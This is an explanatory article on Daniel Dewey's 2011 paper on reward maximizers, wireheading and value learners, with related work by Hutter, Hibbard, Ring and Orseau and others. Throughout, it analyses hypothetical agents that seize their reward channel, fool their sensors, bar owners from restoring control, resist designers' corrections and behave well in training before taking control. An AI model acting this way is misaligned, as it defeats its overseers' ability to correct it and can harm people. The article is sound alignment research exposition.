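# Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011) and the observation-utility maximizer

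## Reward-maximizing agents and Dewey's argument against them

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) is a six-page paper about what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than its makers. Dewey presented it in August 2011 at AGI-11, the Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, while working for the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that a highly intelligent agent built to maximize reward would take control of its reward signal instead of serving human goals. He proposed instead agents that judge possible futures by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and that can learn which utility function is the right one.

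"Learning What to Value" appeared in the proceedings of the AGI-11 conference, published by Springer as volume 6830 of Lecture Notes in Computer Science (pages 309 to 314). Dewey started from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction that a machine more intelligent than any human could design a still better machine, which could do the same again, and so on through an "intelligence explosion". How well human values fared afterward would depend on the goals of the resulting machines, so Dewey considered agents near the limit of intelligence rather than the programs of 2011.

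### Reward as part of what the agent observes

Reinforcement learning means designing or training an agent using a numerical reward. Dewey took his formal model of it from Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). In each cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action, $y_k$, and the environment then responds with an observation, $x_k$. The full record, $y_1x_1y_2x_2\ldots$, is the interaction history.

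Each observation contains a number, the reward $r_k$, alongside whatever else the agent perceives. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of these rewards. Hutter's reason for this arrangement was that humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The reward is their means of doing so, but the agent receives it as one more input, like a pixel from a camera, and it has to reach the agent by some route.

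Hutter's AIXI is the ideal reward-maximizing agent. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its history so far. It gives simpler environments more weight (each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its weight), drops those that its observations contradict, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it, but it remains a standard reference point. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. They call it optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments under AIXI's weighting, though a specialist may beat it in a particular environment. That was enough for Dewey's purpose, because if better reinforcement learners approach AIXI's behaviour, one can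 reason about where they are heading without knowing the details of any algorithm.

### Formula (1) and the physical agent

Dewey simplified AIXI's rule for choosing actions and adapted it to real machines. The result is his formula (1):

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\; P(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)$$

Here $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. The string $yx_{<k}$ is the history before the current cycle, and $yx_{\le m}$ is a complete history from the first cycle to the last. $P(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)$ is the probability of that complete history, given the history so far and the agent's current action $y_k$. The bracketed term is the total reward from the current cycle to the last. The large sum covers every possible next observation $x_k$ followed by every possible string $yx_{k+1:m}$ of later actions and observations.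 "Arg max" selects the action that makes the whole expression largest. So for each available action, the agent multiplies the total reward in each possible future by the probability of that future, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest result.

A traditional agent is a mathematical function from histories to actions, and nothing in the environment can change that function. To describe machines, Dewey introduced the *agent implementation*, a physical structure that carries out such a function as long as nothing in its environment interferes. Its memory, its processor and the wire that carries its reward are all objects in the world, so a flood can ruin them, and a technician or the agent itself can alter them.

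Dewey also took the environment to be the actual world, which engineers can partly shape but cannot define as they please. The programmer of a simulated chess game can make it true by definition that only checkmate brings reward, but nobody can do that for a robot in a building.

Physical existence also changes the formula. In the same letters, AIXI's rule is

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{y_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(x_{k:m} \mid yx_{<k},\,y_{k:m})$$

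where $\xi$ is the probability that AIXI's weighted mixture of environments gives to the coming observations, once the actions are fixed. Further maximizations stand between the sums. AIXI assumes that at each later cycle it will take the best action available. Formula (1) has only the one maximization, for the action at hand. The agent's later actions belong to the history whose probability it estimates, and it has to predict them much as it predicts the weather.

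Suppose a robot can take a shortcut through a magnetic field that would scramble its program. The shortcut would leave it six cycles for work instead of five, and each cycle of work earns one unit of reward. A planner that assumes its later actions will be optimal expects six units from the shortcut and five from the longer route, so it enters the field. An agent that follows formula (1) predicts that the scrambled program would do something useful in perhaps one of the six cycles, so it takes the longer route.

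Years later, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) returned to this point in *Embedded Agency*, calling AIXI "dualistic" because it stands outside the environment it reasons about. AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so, as Genewein and colleagues explain, it cannot consider itself part of the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, rebuilt the theory around agents that predict their own actions together with their observations, and are therefore uncertain about both themselves and their environment. These agents treat a choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, which can lead two identical copies to cooperate where agents of the older design would betray each other. Dewey's amendment is far more modest. He left $P$ unspecified, so formula (1) gives a standard for good choices but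 does not explain how to build an agent that meets it.

### Wireheading

An agent wireheads when it gains reward, or apparent success, by interfering with how reward is produced or measured instead of doing the task. The word comes from experiments with wires in the brain. Hibbard (2014) recounts that rats that could stimulate their own reward centres preferred doing so to eating, to the point of starvation.

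Researchers also use a wider term, reward hacking, for any way of scoring well on the implemented reward that the designers did not intend. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as one kind of reward hacking and distinguishes it from the rest by what goes wrong. For example, a robot might earn reward when its camera registers no dirt. If it sweeps the dirt under a rug, the camera is working as designed, but the designers have chosen a poor measure, and a better one would help. Dewey's argument is about wireheading, where the robot writes a high number straight into the memory where its reward arrives. Changing the measure would not help then, because the number no longer comes from any measure.

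### The argument

Dewey argues against the *reward maximizer*, an agent that chooses actions by the total reward it predicts it will receive. The steps of his argument are as follows.

1. The final goal of an agent that follows formula (1) is the reward it observes. Nothing else enters the sum.
2. Human goals affect its choices only while reward depends on them. Designers can arrange for a clean floor to bring reward, but the clean floor is then a means to the reward.
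3. Whenever the agent can expect more reward by breaking that dependence, formula (1) selects the action that breaks it.
4. The more intelligent the agent, the more ways it can find to break the dependence, and the better those ways work.
5. Therefore engineering the environment cannot keep a sufficiently intelligent reward maximizer safe. Locks and guards change the price of seizing the reward channel, the physical route by which reward reaches the agent. They leave the goal as it was.

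Most of this argument is nearly true by definition. If the agent follows formula (1), it is hard to see how human goals could influence it except through the reward. The step open to dispute is the claim that intelligence makes the reward channel easier to seize. This is very plausible if the channel's safeguards are fixed, but less obvious if the people guarding it also improve, perhaps with machines of their own. Dewey did not estimate how that contest would go, but he was concerned with agents much more intelligent than their guards, and for those agents the claim needs little further argument.

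### A cleaning robot

For example, a cleaning robot might run for 10 steps and receive at most 1 unit of reward per step. If it cleans, its expected total reward is 8, because some of the dirt is out of reach. It can instead try to seize its reward channel at the start. The attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and yields 10. Otherwise the owner notices and switches the robot off, which yields 0, so the expected reward from trying is $10p$.

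At $p = 0.5$, seizing the channel is worth 5 and cleaning is worth 8, so the robot cleans. At $p = 0.9$, seizing is worth 9, so the robot seizes the channel and leaves the floor dirty. The two options are equal at $p = 0.8$, where both are worth 8. The robot's goal is the same throughout. An owner who watched it only at $p = 0.5$ might well conclude that the reward scheme had taught it to value clean floors. Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse version of the same mistake, in which a system behaves as intended during training because it plans to take control after deployment.

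The owner could try to deter the robot by deducting $L$ units of reward for a failed attempt. Seizing the channel then has an expected reward of $10p - L(1-p)$, and the threshold above which the robot prefers to seize it becomes $p = (8+L)/(10+L)$. A penalty of 10 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, and a penalty of 90 raises it to 0.98. No finite penalty raises it to 1, so a robot that is certain enough of success still seizes the channel.

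Giving the agent the full reward of 10 for honest work does better, at least in theory, because the agent then gains nothing extra by seizing the reward channel. Outside the example, this offers little reassurance. The owner may later stop giving the full reward, and controlling the channel protects the agent against that. The channel may also be able to carry larger rewards than the owner meant to send.

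Demski and Garrabrant consider a cleverer defence, in which the reward-giver is built into the agent as a black box. The box, perhaps itself intelligent, works out what rewards humans would want to give and punishes any attempt to modify it. They conclude that an agent that understands the situation will still be motivated to take control of the box. This is the cleaning robot example with a very large $L$ and a very small $p$, and the defence holds only as long as the box can outwit the agent that contains it.

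### Drugs, satiation and resources

Hutter had considered wireheading before Dewey and was not much troubled by it. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the humans who reward it, and that if no humans rewarded AIXI, it might hack its reward feedback directly. He expected AIXI not to hack its feedback because doing so was unlikely to improve its long-term survival, which is much the same reason most people avoid hard drugs.

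The reassurance depends on circumstances that the agent can change. Survival matters under AIXI's rule only because a dead agent collects no reward. If the agent can tamper with its reward channel without damaging the hardware it depends on, it has no reason to abstain, unlike a person whose body would be harmed by drugs.

Dewey found a second fault in the comparison. Pleasure sates people and makes them less active, but nothing in formula (1) corresponds to satiation, so a wireheading machine need not become as inactive and harmless as a sated addict. An agent that has seized its reward still chooses whatever raises the expected sum, which now means protecting the reward. Suppose the cleaning robot has secured 1 unit per step for the next ten steps, with one chance in ten that the owner will restore the channel after the fifth. The expected loss is 0.5 units. If barring the door removes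 the risk, the robot bars it, and gives up no reward by doing so because the reward now arrives whatever it does. On Dewey's account, a more capable agent with a longer life would go on to gather energy, space and time, and to free itself from interference, so that nobody could ever interrupt the reward. That could be very bad for the humans who need the same resources.

Omohundro (2008) described the pattern more generally in *The basic AI drives*, arguing that systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He also expected almost all of them to protect their measurement of utility from corruption. A reward maximizer is an exception, because it has reason to protect whatever supplies its reward, even if that source is corrupted.

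Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), who belonged to the Singularity Institute's circle, raised an early doubt about how dangerous such an agent could become. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, they cited Dewey for the claim that a reinforcement learner may hijack its own reward. But they thought it might never become superintelligent, because an agent that does not model itself cannot protect or improve its own hardware. That is a fair point about AIXI as Hutter wrote it, but it is much weaker against an agent that predicts its own later actions and can therefore see that damage to its program would reduce its reward.

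Hutter later helped make the case for worry. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that must learn its goal from its observations. People send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute that. It therefore has an incentive to intervene in the provision of reward. Dewey reached a similar conclusion by taking observed reward to be the agent's goal from the outset, while Cohen and colleagues show how an agent could infer that goal. They also extend the point about resources. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would, under two assumptions, outcompete people for energy and leave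 them none for growing food.

Dewey's argument applies to agents that actually choose by predicted reward, and whether reinforcement learning produces such agents in practice is a separate dispute. Theorists of ideal agents widely accepted his diagnosis. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, treat the incentive to shortcut the reward sensor as the known defect of reinforcement learning for generally intelligent agents, and look for a way to use the reward as evidence about a goal. Dewey's own remedy was to have the agent score possible futures with a utility function it already has, so that later reward signals have no value in themselves.

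## The observation-utility maximizer and the value learner, 2011

Dewey's first replacement changes only one part of formula (1). In place of the sum of rewards, *Learning What to Value* has a utility function $U$, which takes a complete interaction history and returns a number. This is formula (2):

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} U(yx_{\le m})\; P(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)$$

Dewey credited the idea to Nick Hay's *Optimal Agents* (2007), written at the University of Auckland. An agent that follows formula (2) is an *observation-utility maximizer*. It evaluates possible futures as a reward maximizer does, but by their utility instead of their total reward. A reward number may still appear among its observations, but it matters only if $U$ depends on it.

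$U$ has a harder job than adding up rewards. A cleaning robot's history is a long list of motor commands and camera images, and the state of the floor is not on the list. $U$ therefore has to infer what happened in the room and then value it. In an April 2011 draft of the paper, Dewey wrote these two jobs separately. With $w$ standing for an outcome in the world, the score of a history was

$$\sum_{w} U(w)\,P(w \mid yx_{\le m})$$

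If a clean room is worth 1 and a dirty one is worth 0, a history that makes it 70% likely that the room is clean scores 0.7. The published version puts the inference inside $U$, which shortens the formula and makes the difficulty easier to overlook.

Now let $U$ be the number of steps for which the room is actually clean. Cleaning still gives the robot an expected utility of 8. Seizing the reward channel, which succeeds with probability $p$, was previously worth $10p$. It is now worth 0, because the floor stays dirty whether the attempt succeeds or fails. The robot therefore cleans at every value of $p$, and its owner no longer needs locks or penalties to keep it away from the channel.

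### Why the agent leaves its utility function alone

The problem may seem to have only moved to the robot's utility function, which sits in its memory. A capable robot could replace that function with a function $U'$ that returns 10 for every history. It would then have no reason to clean, because anything it did would earn the maximum score under $U'$.

But the robot has to decide before it makes the change, when formula (2) still contains $U$. The robot predicts a future in which it installs $U'$ and stands idle in a dirty room. $U$ gives that future 0 and gives cleaning 8. The 10 that $U'$ would return is not part of the calculation. Similarly, a robot that planted a false memory of a clean floor would stop working afterward, and the present $U$ gives that future a low score. Jürgen Schmidhuber had reached a similar conclusion in 2009 about agents able to rewrite their own code.

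The argument has exceptions. Dewey noted that a utility function might directly value futures in which the agent alters itself. An agent might also accept a change as part of a bargain. Suppose the owner offers to move the furniture, putting more of the dirt within reach, if the robot accepts a new function that also counts the hallway. If the robot expects the bargain to keep the room clean for 9 steps, accepting scores higher under its present $U$.

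The agent also protects $U$ from its designers, which is less welcome. Suppose they forgot to penalize broken vases and want to add a penalty that would slow the robot down, leaving the room clean for 7 steps. Under the present $U$, the correction is worth 7 and leaving the robot unchanged is worth 8, so the robot has a reason to prevent the correction. An observation-utility maximizer is therefore safe from one kind of corruption only to the extent that somebody wrote the right function beforehand, and nobody knows how to write down what humans value.

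### The value learner

Dewey's second design, the *value learner*, starts out uncertain about which utility function is right. It has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that gives each a probability in the light of the interaction history. It follows formula (3):

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} P_1(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k) \sum_{U} U(yx_{\le m})\,P_2(U \mid yx_{\le m})$$

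$P_1$ is the earlier $P$, the probability of a history. $P_2(U \mid yx_{\le m})$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given that history. The inner sum averages the history's utility over the pool of utility functions, weighted by $P_2$, so a history scores well if the utility functions that are probable given that history assign it high utility.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a post about Dewey's design, illustrates it with a drone that brings someone a sandwich and can fly either to the person's workplace or to their home. Suppose one utility function in the pool gives 1 for delivery to the workplace and the other gives 1 for delivery to the home, and the drone starts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Flying straight to the workplace has an expected score of 0.6, and flying home has 0.4. If the drone can phone first, it expects to learn which function is right and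 then satisfy it, for a score of 0.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the delay. It therefore phones without having been programmed to ask, because under formula (3) learning about the goal can raise its expected score.

The designers have to supply the pool, $P_2$, and a way of predicting the world. They also have to put the functions in the pool on a common scale. Doubling every number in the "home" function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but a drone that cannot phone would now score flying home at 0.8 and fly there, even though the customer is still more likely to be at the workplace.

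The value learner differs from a reinforcement learner in its use of $P_2$. Suppose an owner presses a button marked "good" when satisfied. A reward maximizer's goal is the press itself, whoever makes it, while a value learner treats the press as an observation that can bear on what the owner wants. Under $P_2$, a press by the owner's finger can count as strong evidence and a press by the robot's own arm as no evidence at all. According to the abstract of *Learning What to Value*, such agents can learn any utility function, provided that the designers give them an idea of what counts as evidence about it.

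That is a large condition, and Dewey acknowledged that he had supplied neither the pool nor the probabilities. Formula (3) specifies how an agent should act once it has both, but it includes no method for deciding whether a smile, a spoken order or a signed contract is evidence about human goals, or how much each should count.

There is also a sense in which a value learner has a fixed goal after all. Define $U^*(yx_{\le m})$ as the whole inner sum of formula (3), and the formula turns back into formula (2) with $U^*$ as its utility function. The argument against self-modification then applies to $U^*$. The agent will change its mind about which function in the pool is right, as intended, but it has the same reason to protect $P_2$ from revision as the cleaning robot had to protect $U$. The designers can afford to be ignorant about human goals, but not to be badly wrong about how the agent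 should learn them. (Dewey also held that the agent could not steer this learning to suit itself, a claim that later researchers took apart.)

### The dispute over the April draft

Readers began arguing about the draft before Dewey knew whether the conference would accept it. On 25 April 2011, in a Usenet discussion named after the paper, *Learning What to Value*, Tim Tyler recommended it as one of the most important recent papers on the philosophy of machine intelligence. Curt Welch replied much less politely the same day.

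Welch agreed that sufficiently intelligent reward maximizers would wirehead, but thought Dewey had missed that the proposed replacements were reward maximizers too. Welch argued that any real version must contain hardware that calculates expected value, so one can regard it as two machines, one that calculates the value and one that picks actions to maximize the output. A clever enough agent can modify the first machine whether engineers count it as part of the agent or of the environment. Welch could think of many ways to reduce the problem, such as tying the calculation so closely to the rest of the machine that tampering would destroy both, but could think of no design that removed it. Tyler partly agreed. He expected systems like Dewey's to wirehead unless their builders took special care, though he saw some advantage in wiring the goal in, since the agent would not have to reconstruct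 it from a reward signal.

Dewey answered that an observation-utility maximizer applies its current utility function to the futures it predicts, rather than aiming for a high output from its evaluator. A reward maximizer, by contrast, predicts its future rewards and acts to make them large. An observation-utility maximizer may well be able to alter its utility function, but Dewey asked how doing so would bring about futures that score highly by the current one.

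This reading of formula (2) is correct, but Welch's phrase "maximize the output of that calculation" obscures the difference. Two cleaning robots with identical hardware could both consider rewriting their evaluators to always show 10. One uses its current evaluator to score the future it predicts, in which the floor is dirty, and gets 0. The other predicts what its evaluator will show at the end of that future, and gets 10. Both contain a physical value calculator, as Welch said they must, but only the second has a motive to tamper with it.

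Dewey did not show how someone building the first robot could be sure they had not built the second. Welch doubted that practical machines would work by predicting whole futures. He expected them to learn which actions had led to reward in similar circumstances, so they would need to predict only reward. Tyler thought Dewey's model was more practical than Welch did, because a machine could predict at a high level of abstraction and bundle its actions into habits. If capable machines come to work as Welch expected, formula (2) does not describe them, and we can infer little about what they would do from Dewey's defence of it.

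Welch liked the value learner and suggested making one by implanting sensors in people's brains, broadcasting their reward signals, and having robots maximize some combined measure of them. He immediately saw that the robots could wirehead by faking the signals. They could do this because they would still be reward maximizers, with a reward signal that passes through people's brains first. A true value learner would use the brain signals as evidence about what people want, so it would disregard any signal it knew to be fake.

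### Two equivalences

Bill Hibbard made the objection in mathematical form. Take any agent of the kind described in the draft, and define its reward as zero in every cycle except the last, where

$$r_m = \sum_{w} U(w)\,P(w \mid yx_{\le m})$$

The total reward of each history now equals the score that Dewey's agent would give it, so a reward maximizer with this reward chooses the same actions. Hibbard concluded that if reward maximizers behave badly, Dewey's agents must too.

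Dewey replied that rewards in reinforcement learning are part of the agent's observations and come from the environment, so an agent whose rewards are instead defined by an equation is not a reward maximizer.

Hibbard's algebra is correct, but the reply refutes his conclusion. His $r_m$ is a function of the history, not a signal sent to the agent, so there is no reward channel for the agent to seize. The identical behaviour of the two agents also counts against Hibbard, because if the original agent leaves its utility function alone, so does his version. Dewey's first kind of agent is dangerous because its reward is a number it observes, and Hibbard's construction removes that feature.

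Dewey's own draft gave a second equivalence by showing that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximizer. Let $A$ be any rule that maps histories to actions. Let $U$ be 1 if every action $y_n$ in the history equals $A(yx_{<n})$, the action $A$ would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes this $U$ does whatever $A$ does.

One critic complained that this is trivial, because the new agent runs $A$ to find an action, labels that action 1, and then picks it because of the label, so the last two steps don't change the action. A defender answered that those steps are what make it a utility maximizer, and that the construction refutes the claim that the framework cannot describe some agents. Both are right, but the result is awkward for Dewey. The draft conceded that observation-utility maximizers have no characteristic behaviour in common, because the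 class contains every agent. It even contains the reward maximizer, since formula (2) selects the same actions as formula (1) when $U$ is the sum of the rewards in the history. That agent would seize its reward channel while preserving its utility function. Formula (2) therefore protects whatever goal the designers put into $U$, so it protects a clean floor only if $U$ is about the floor.

Another commenter objected that the paper leaves both of its probability functions unspecified. The commenter considered this a common failing in AI design, where designers can always hide a framework's problems in parts "to be filled in later", but admitted that their own preferred decision theory had a similar gap. In Dewey's paper, the gap in $P_2$ is the more serious one. AIXI's weighted mixture offers at least a starting point for $P_1$, and a bad $P_1$ makes predictions that turn out false. Observations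 cannot expose a bad $P_2$ in this way, because $P_2$ determines what the agent takes each observation to show about its goal.

### Reception at the conference

*Learning What to Value* was one of 54 papers accepted from 103 submissions to the AGI-11 conference, held in Mountain View, California. Dewey reported that most people there understood the basic argument that powerful reinforcement learners would behave badly and that the field needed other frameworks. Conveying this argument had been his main aim, and his conversations with most people went little further. Almost nobody seemed persuaded that the problem was urgent or that anyone could solve it.

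A survey of 60 participants suggests why. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel questioned them by email after the conference, and AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* (2018) gives the results. Nearly half expected artificial general intelligence before 2030, so they did not think it was far off, but about 85% expected it to be good for humankind.

### General utility functions for AIXI

Others soon tried putting general utility functions into AIXI. Alex Mennen's December 2012 post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, describes a version by a writer called Anja that replaces the sum of rewards with a single utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations. This version makes the same change to the formula as Dewey's but keeps AIXI's assumption that the agent will always act optimally in the future.

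A rigorous general treatment did not come until 2025, when Wyeth and Hutter defined AIXI for any continuous utility function over histories in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Part of their motive is the same as Dewey's. They accept that AIXI's drive for reward could lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, and they want a utility function that users can specify.

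Their first difficulty is that some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions partway through a history, and no algorithm can remove all of these. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. Many theorists interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it can equally represent ignorance about what comes next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst continuation.

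The choice can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by one half, and the weight halves with each later step. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, the smallest reward in the example, so always taking the risk is worth 4/3 and the agent takes it. Anyone writing a utility function for such an agent therefore has to decide how to value a history that breaks off.

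The second difficulty is that an agent with no last cycle may have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter imagine an agent that gets a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. Pressing at step 2 is worth 1/2, and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99. The agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. Dewey's formulas avoid this problem because they have a last cycle $m$, so if the number of actions is finite, at least one is always best or tied for best.

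An agent that lives forever avoids this trap if its utility function is continuous. A utility function is continuous if, along any history, the amount by which later events can change the utility shrinks toward zero. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because an agent that has waited a million steps can still end up with almost 1 or with 0. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous.

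The cleaning robot passes the test if each clean step counts half as much as the one before and $U$ uses only the history up to step $t$ to determine whether the room was clean at that step. But if $U$ is meant to reflect what really happened, later evidence should be able to change how it scores earlier steps. For example, a letter might arrive years later proving that the floor was dirty all along. If $U$ allows for such a letter at any time, however late, it is no longer continuous, and the theorem does not guarantee that the robot has an optimal policy.

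## Deceived sensors and manipulated learning, 2011 to 2021

Formula (2) gives the cleaning robot no motive to seize a reward channel or rewrite its utility function, but the robot still has to judge the room through a camera. It could hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. Every later image in its history would show a clean floor, whether or not the room was clean.

Dewey answered that tampering leaves evidence, because the robot's history includes its own actions, such as the commands that moved the arm, lifted the photograph and hung it up. A well-designed $U$ discounts the images that follow those commands.

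Much depends on whether $U$ is well-designed. Suppose $U$ assigns probability $q$ to the false picture being real. Covering the camera then has an expected score of $10q$, against 8 for honest cleaning, so the robot covers the camera whenever $q$ is above 0.8. Each trick has its own $q$. If $U$ correctly rejects forty-nine ways of faking a clean floor but gives the fiftieth a 90% chance of being real, the robot uses the fiftieth, because its expected score is 9. A cleverer robot can think of more tricks, so an unchanged $U$ that was good enough last year may fail now.

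### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau presented a general model of such tricks at the same 2011 conference, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their delusion box is an imagined device between the world and the agent's senses. In each cycle, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

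An agent that maximizes observed reward can program the box to report the highest possible reward, which is 1 in this model. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that its world contains a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects in such a world if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even on the generous assumption that every world without a box pays the full reward. So the agent starts using the box no later than when

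$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is about 0.67 if honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, and about 0.83 if it brings 0.8. The agent can find out by experiment whether the box exists, so $P$ can rise above any threshold below 1.

Ring and Orseau argued that two other kinds of agent would use the box as well. One has a goal defined on its observations and prefers to reach it early, so it fakes the signs of success whenever that is faster than doing the real work. The other is scored on how well it predicts its next observation, so it has the box produce a sequence that is trivial to predict. They argued that an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box, because observations it had written itself would teach it nothing about the outside world.

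The reward-seeking agent only has to fake the reward number, so it can keep observing the world accurately. Ring and Orseau also argued that if the environment can rewrite the agent's program, the reward-seeking agent will, under reasonable circumstances, behave exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. This supports Dewey's point that a wireheaded machine is not necessarily as harmless as a sated addict.

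None of this refutes Dewey's answer about sensors, because the goal-seeking agent's utility function depends only on observations, while Dewey's $U$ also depends on actions, and the program sent to the box is an action. But the easiest way to define a goal is by what the sensors report, and Ring and Orseau show that an agent with such a goal will program the box to make its sensors report success.

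### Utility computed on a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way for a utility function to see past the box. The first step is to infer a model of the environment from the history of actions and observations. Hibbard takes the single program $M$ that best explains the history $h$, giving preference to shorter programs. The second step is to compute utility on the states of that model:

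$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, M)\; u_M(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is one possible history of the model's internal states, such as the state of each part of the floor at each moment. The formula has the same form as the sum over outcomes in Dewey's April draft. Hibbard adds an account of where the outcomes and their probabilities come from.

Hibbard explained the idea using two dogs that were out of sight as Hibbard wrote. The house was quiet, so Hibbard believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. A film of happy dogs would not have changed that judgement, because Hibbard's model of the world includes the fact that films are make-believe.

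The paper works through two small examples. In the first, the agent scores a point whenever its guess matches a hidden variable that it never observes. It can observe two related variables, and all three usually follow a repeating pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them flips and disturbs the pattern. The agent can overwrite what it sees, but it would then miss the disturbances and guess less accurately, so it leaves its senses alone. In the second, the agent has to guess the next value of a variable that it observes. The variable takes a new random value every four steps, so an agent that watches it is right 87.5% of the time, while an agent that keeps overwriting what it sees is right 50% of the time.

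Hibbard acknowledged that two examples do not amount to a general proof. In both, the agent keeps observing because it needs new information. In a deterministic world, an agent that had already learned an accurate model would place no extra value on further observation.

The approach also requires assumptions about the world. Designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they must describe what they care about and hope the description later matches something in the model. One of Hibbard's examples is a function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find John Smith and his health in its learned model, and if it finds no match, it fails or keeps looking.

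For the cleaning robot, $q$ now measures how far the learned model mistakes a photograph for a floor. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* plays down this danger on the grounds that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. But the agent itself would score that outcome badly, and it can learn from a few such mistakes if it survives them. Mistaking a photograph for a floor raises the robot's score, and later events may never reveal the error, so a robot that searches for high-scoring plans is likely to find one that relies on it.

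Designers who cannot write a suitable description might try to teach one with labelled examples. Demski's post *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers a system that learns to recognize bridge-building from such examples. If it judges camera images, it has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Its trainers can label such videos as failures, but they can't anticipate every trick. If it judges the states of its world model instead, it might reject a new trick because the plan doesn't involve building a bridge.

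Even then, the system might conclude that "building a bridge" means whatever its trainers labelled as building a bridge in this set of examples. That reading fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and no further label can rule it out. Demski suggested asking people to classify imaginary cases, including worlds that contain no trainers. The system would then have to explain its model of the world in terms that people understand, which is also hard.

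### Proofs about self-modification

Hibbard also proved a version of the argument that an agent will leave its utility function alone. In each cycle, the agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow from then on, scoring both by its present utility function. The agent never switches policy if it discounts the future at a constant rate, the environment cannot read or alter its program, and it switches only for a strict improvement.

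Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped the last assumption and compared three agents:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Its best plan is to install a function that always returns 1.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will choose its later actions, whatever it does to itself. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident, like the planner that entered the magnetic field.
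- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and predicts how a modification would change its later actions. Any policy it switches to will still act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that the agent actually reaches.

Formula (2) describes a realistic agent, so the result supports Dewey, but it does not cover deceived sensors. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic chess player could still alter the program that reports the game. They also warn that if learning works by replacing the agent's utility function, a realistic agent has a reason to remove its own ability to learn. Dewey's value learner avoids this because a single fixed rule, $P_2$, governs all its learning. However, the agent may be able to influence the output of $P_2$.

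### The uptake of value learning

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on *value learning* credits the proposal to Dewey's 2011 paper. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he imagined an AI whose goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. Nate Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a report on the value learning problem, from which Everitt and Hutter list three difficulties: whether the agent will accept correction, whether it will generalize from its examples in unforeseen ways, and whether it can identify what people care about within its own model of the world.

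Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied whether a value learner would have reason to learn honestly. Dewey had said in a footnote that an agent cannot purposefully shift the probability of any utility function. This is true of ordinary rational beliefs, because an agent that knew what the evidence would show would already have updated on it. Before it phones, the sandwich drone gives the workplace a probability of 0.6. It sees a 0.6 chance that the call will raise this to 1 and a 0.4 chance that the call will lower it to 0, so its expected probability after the call is still 0.6.

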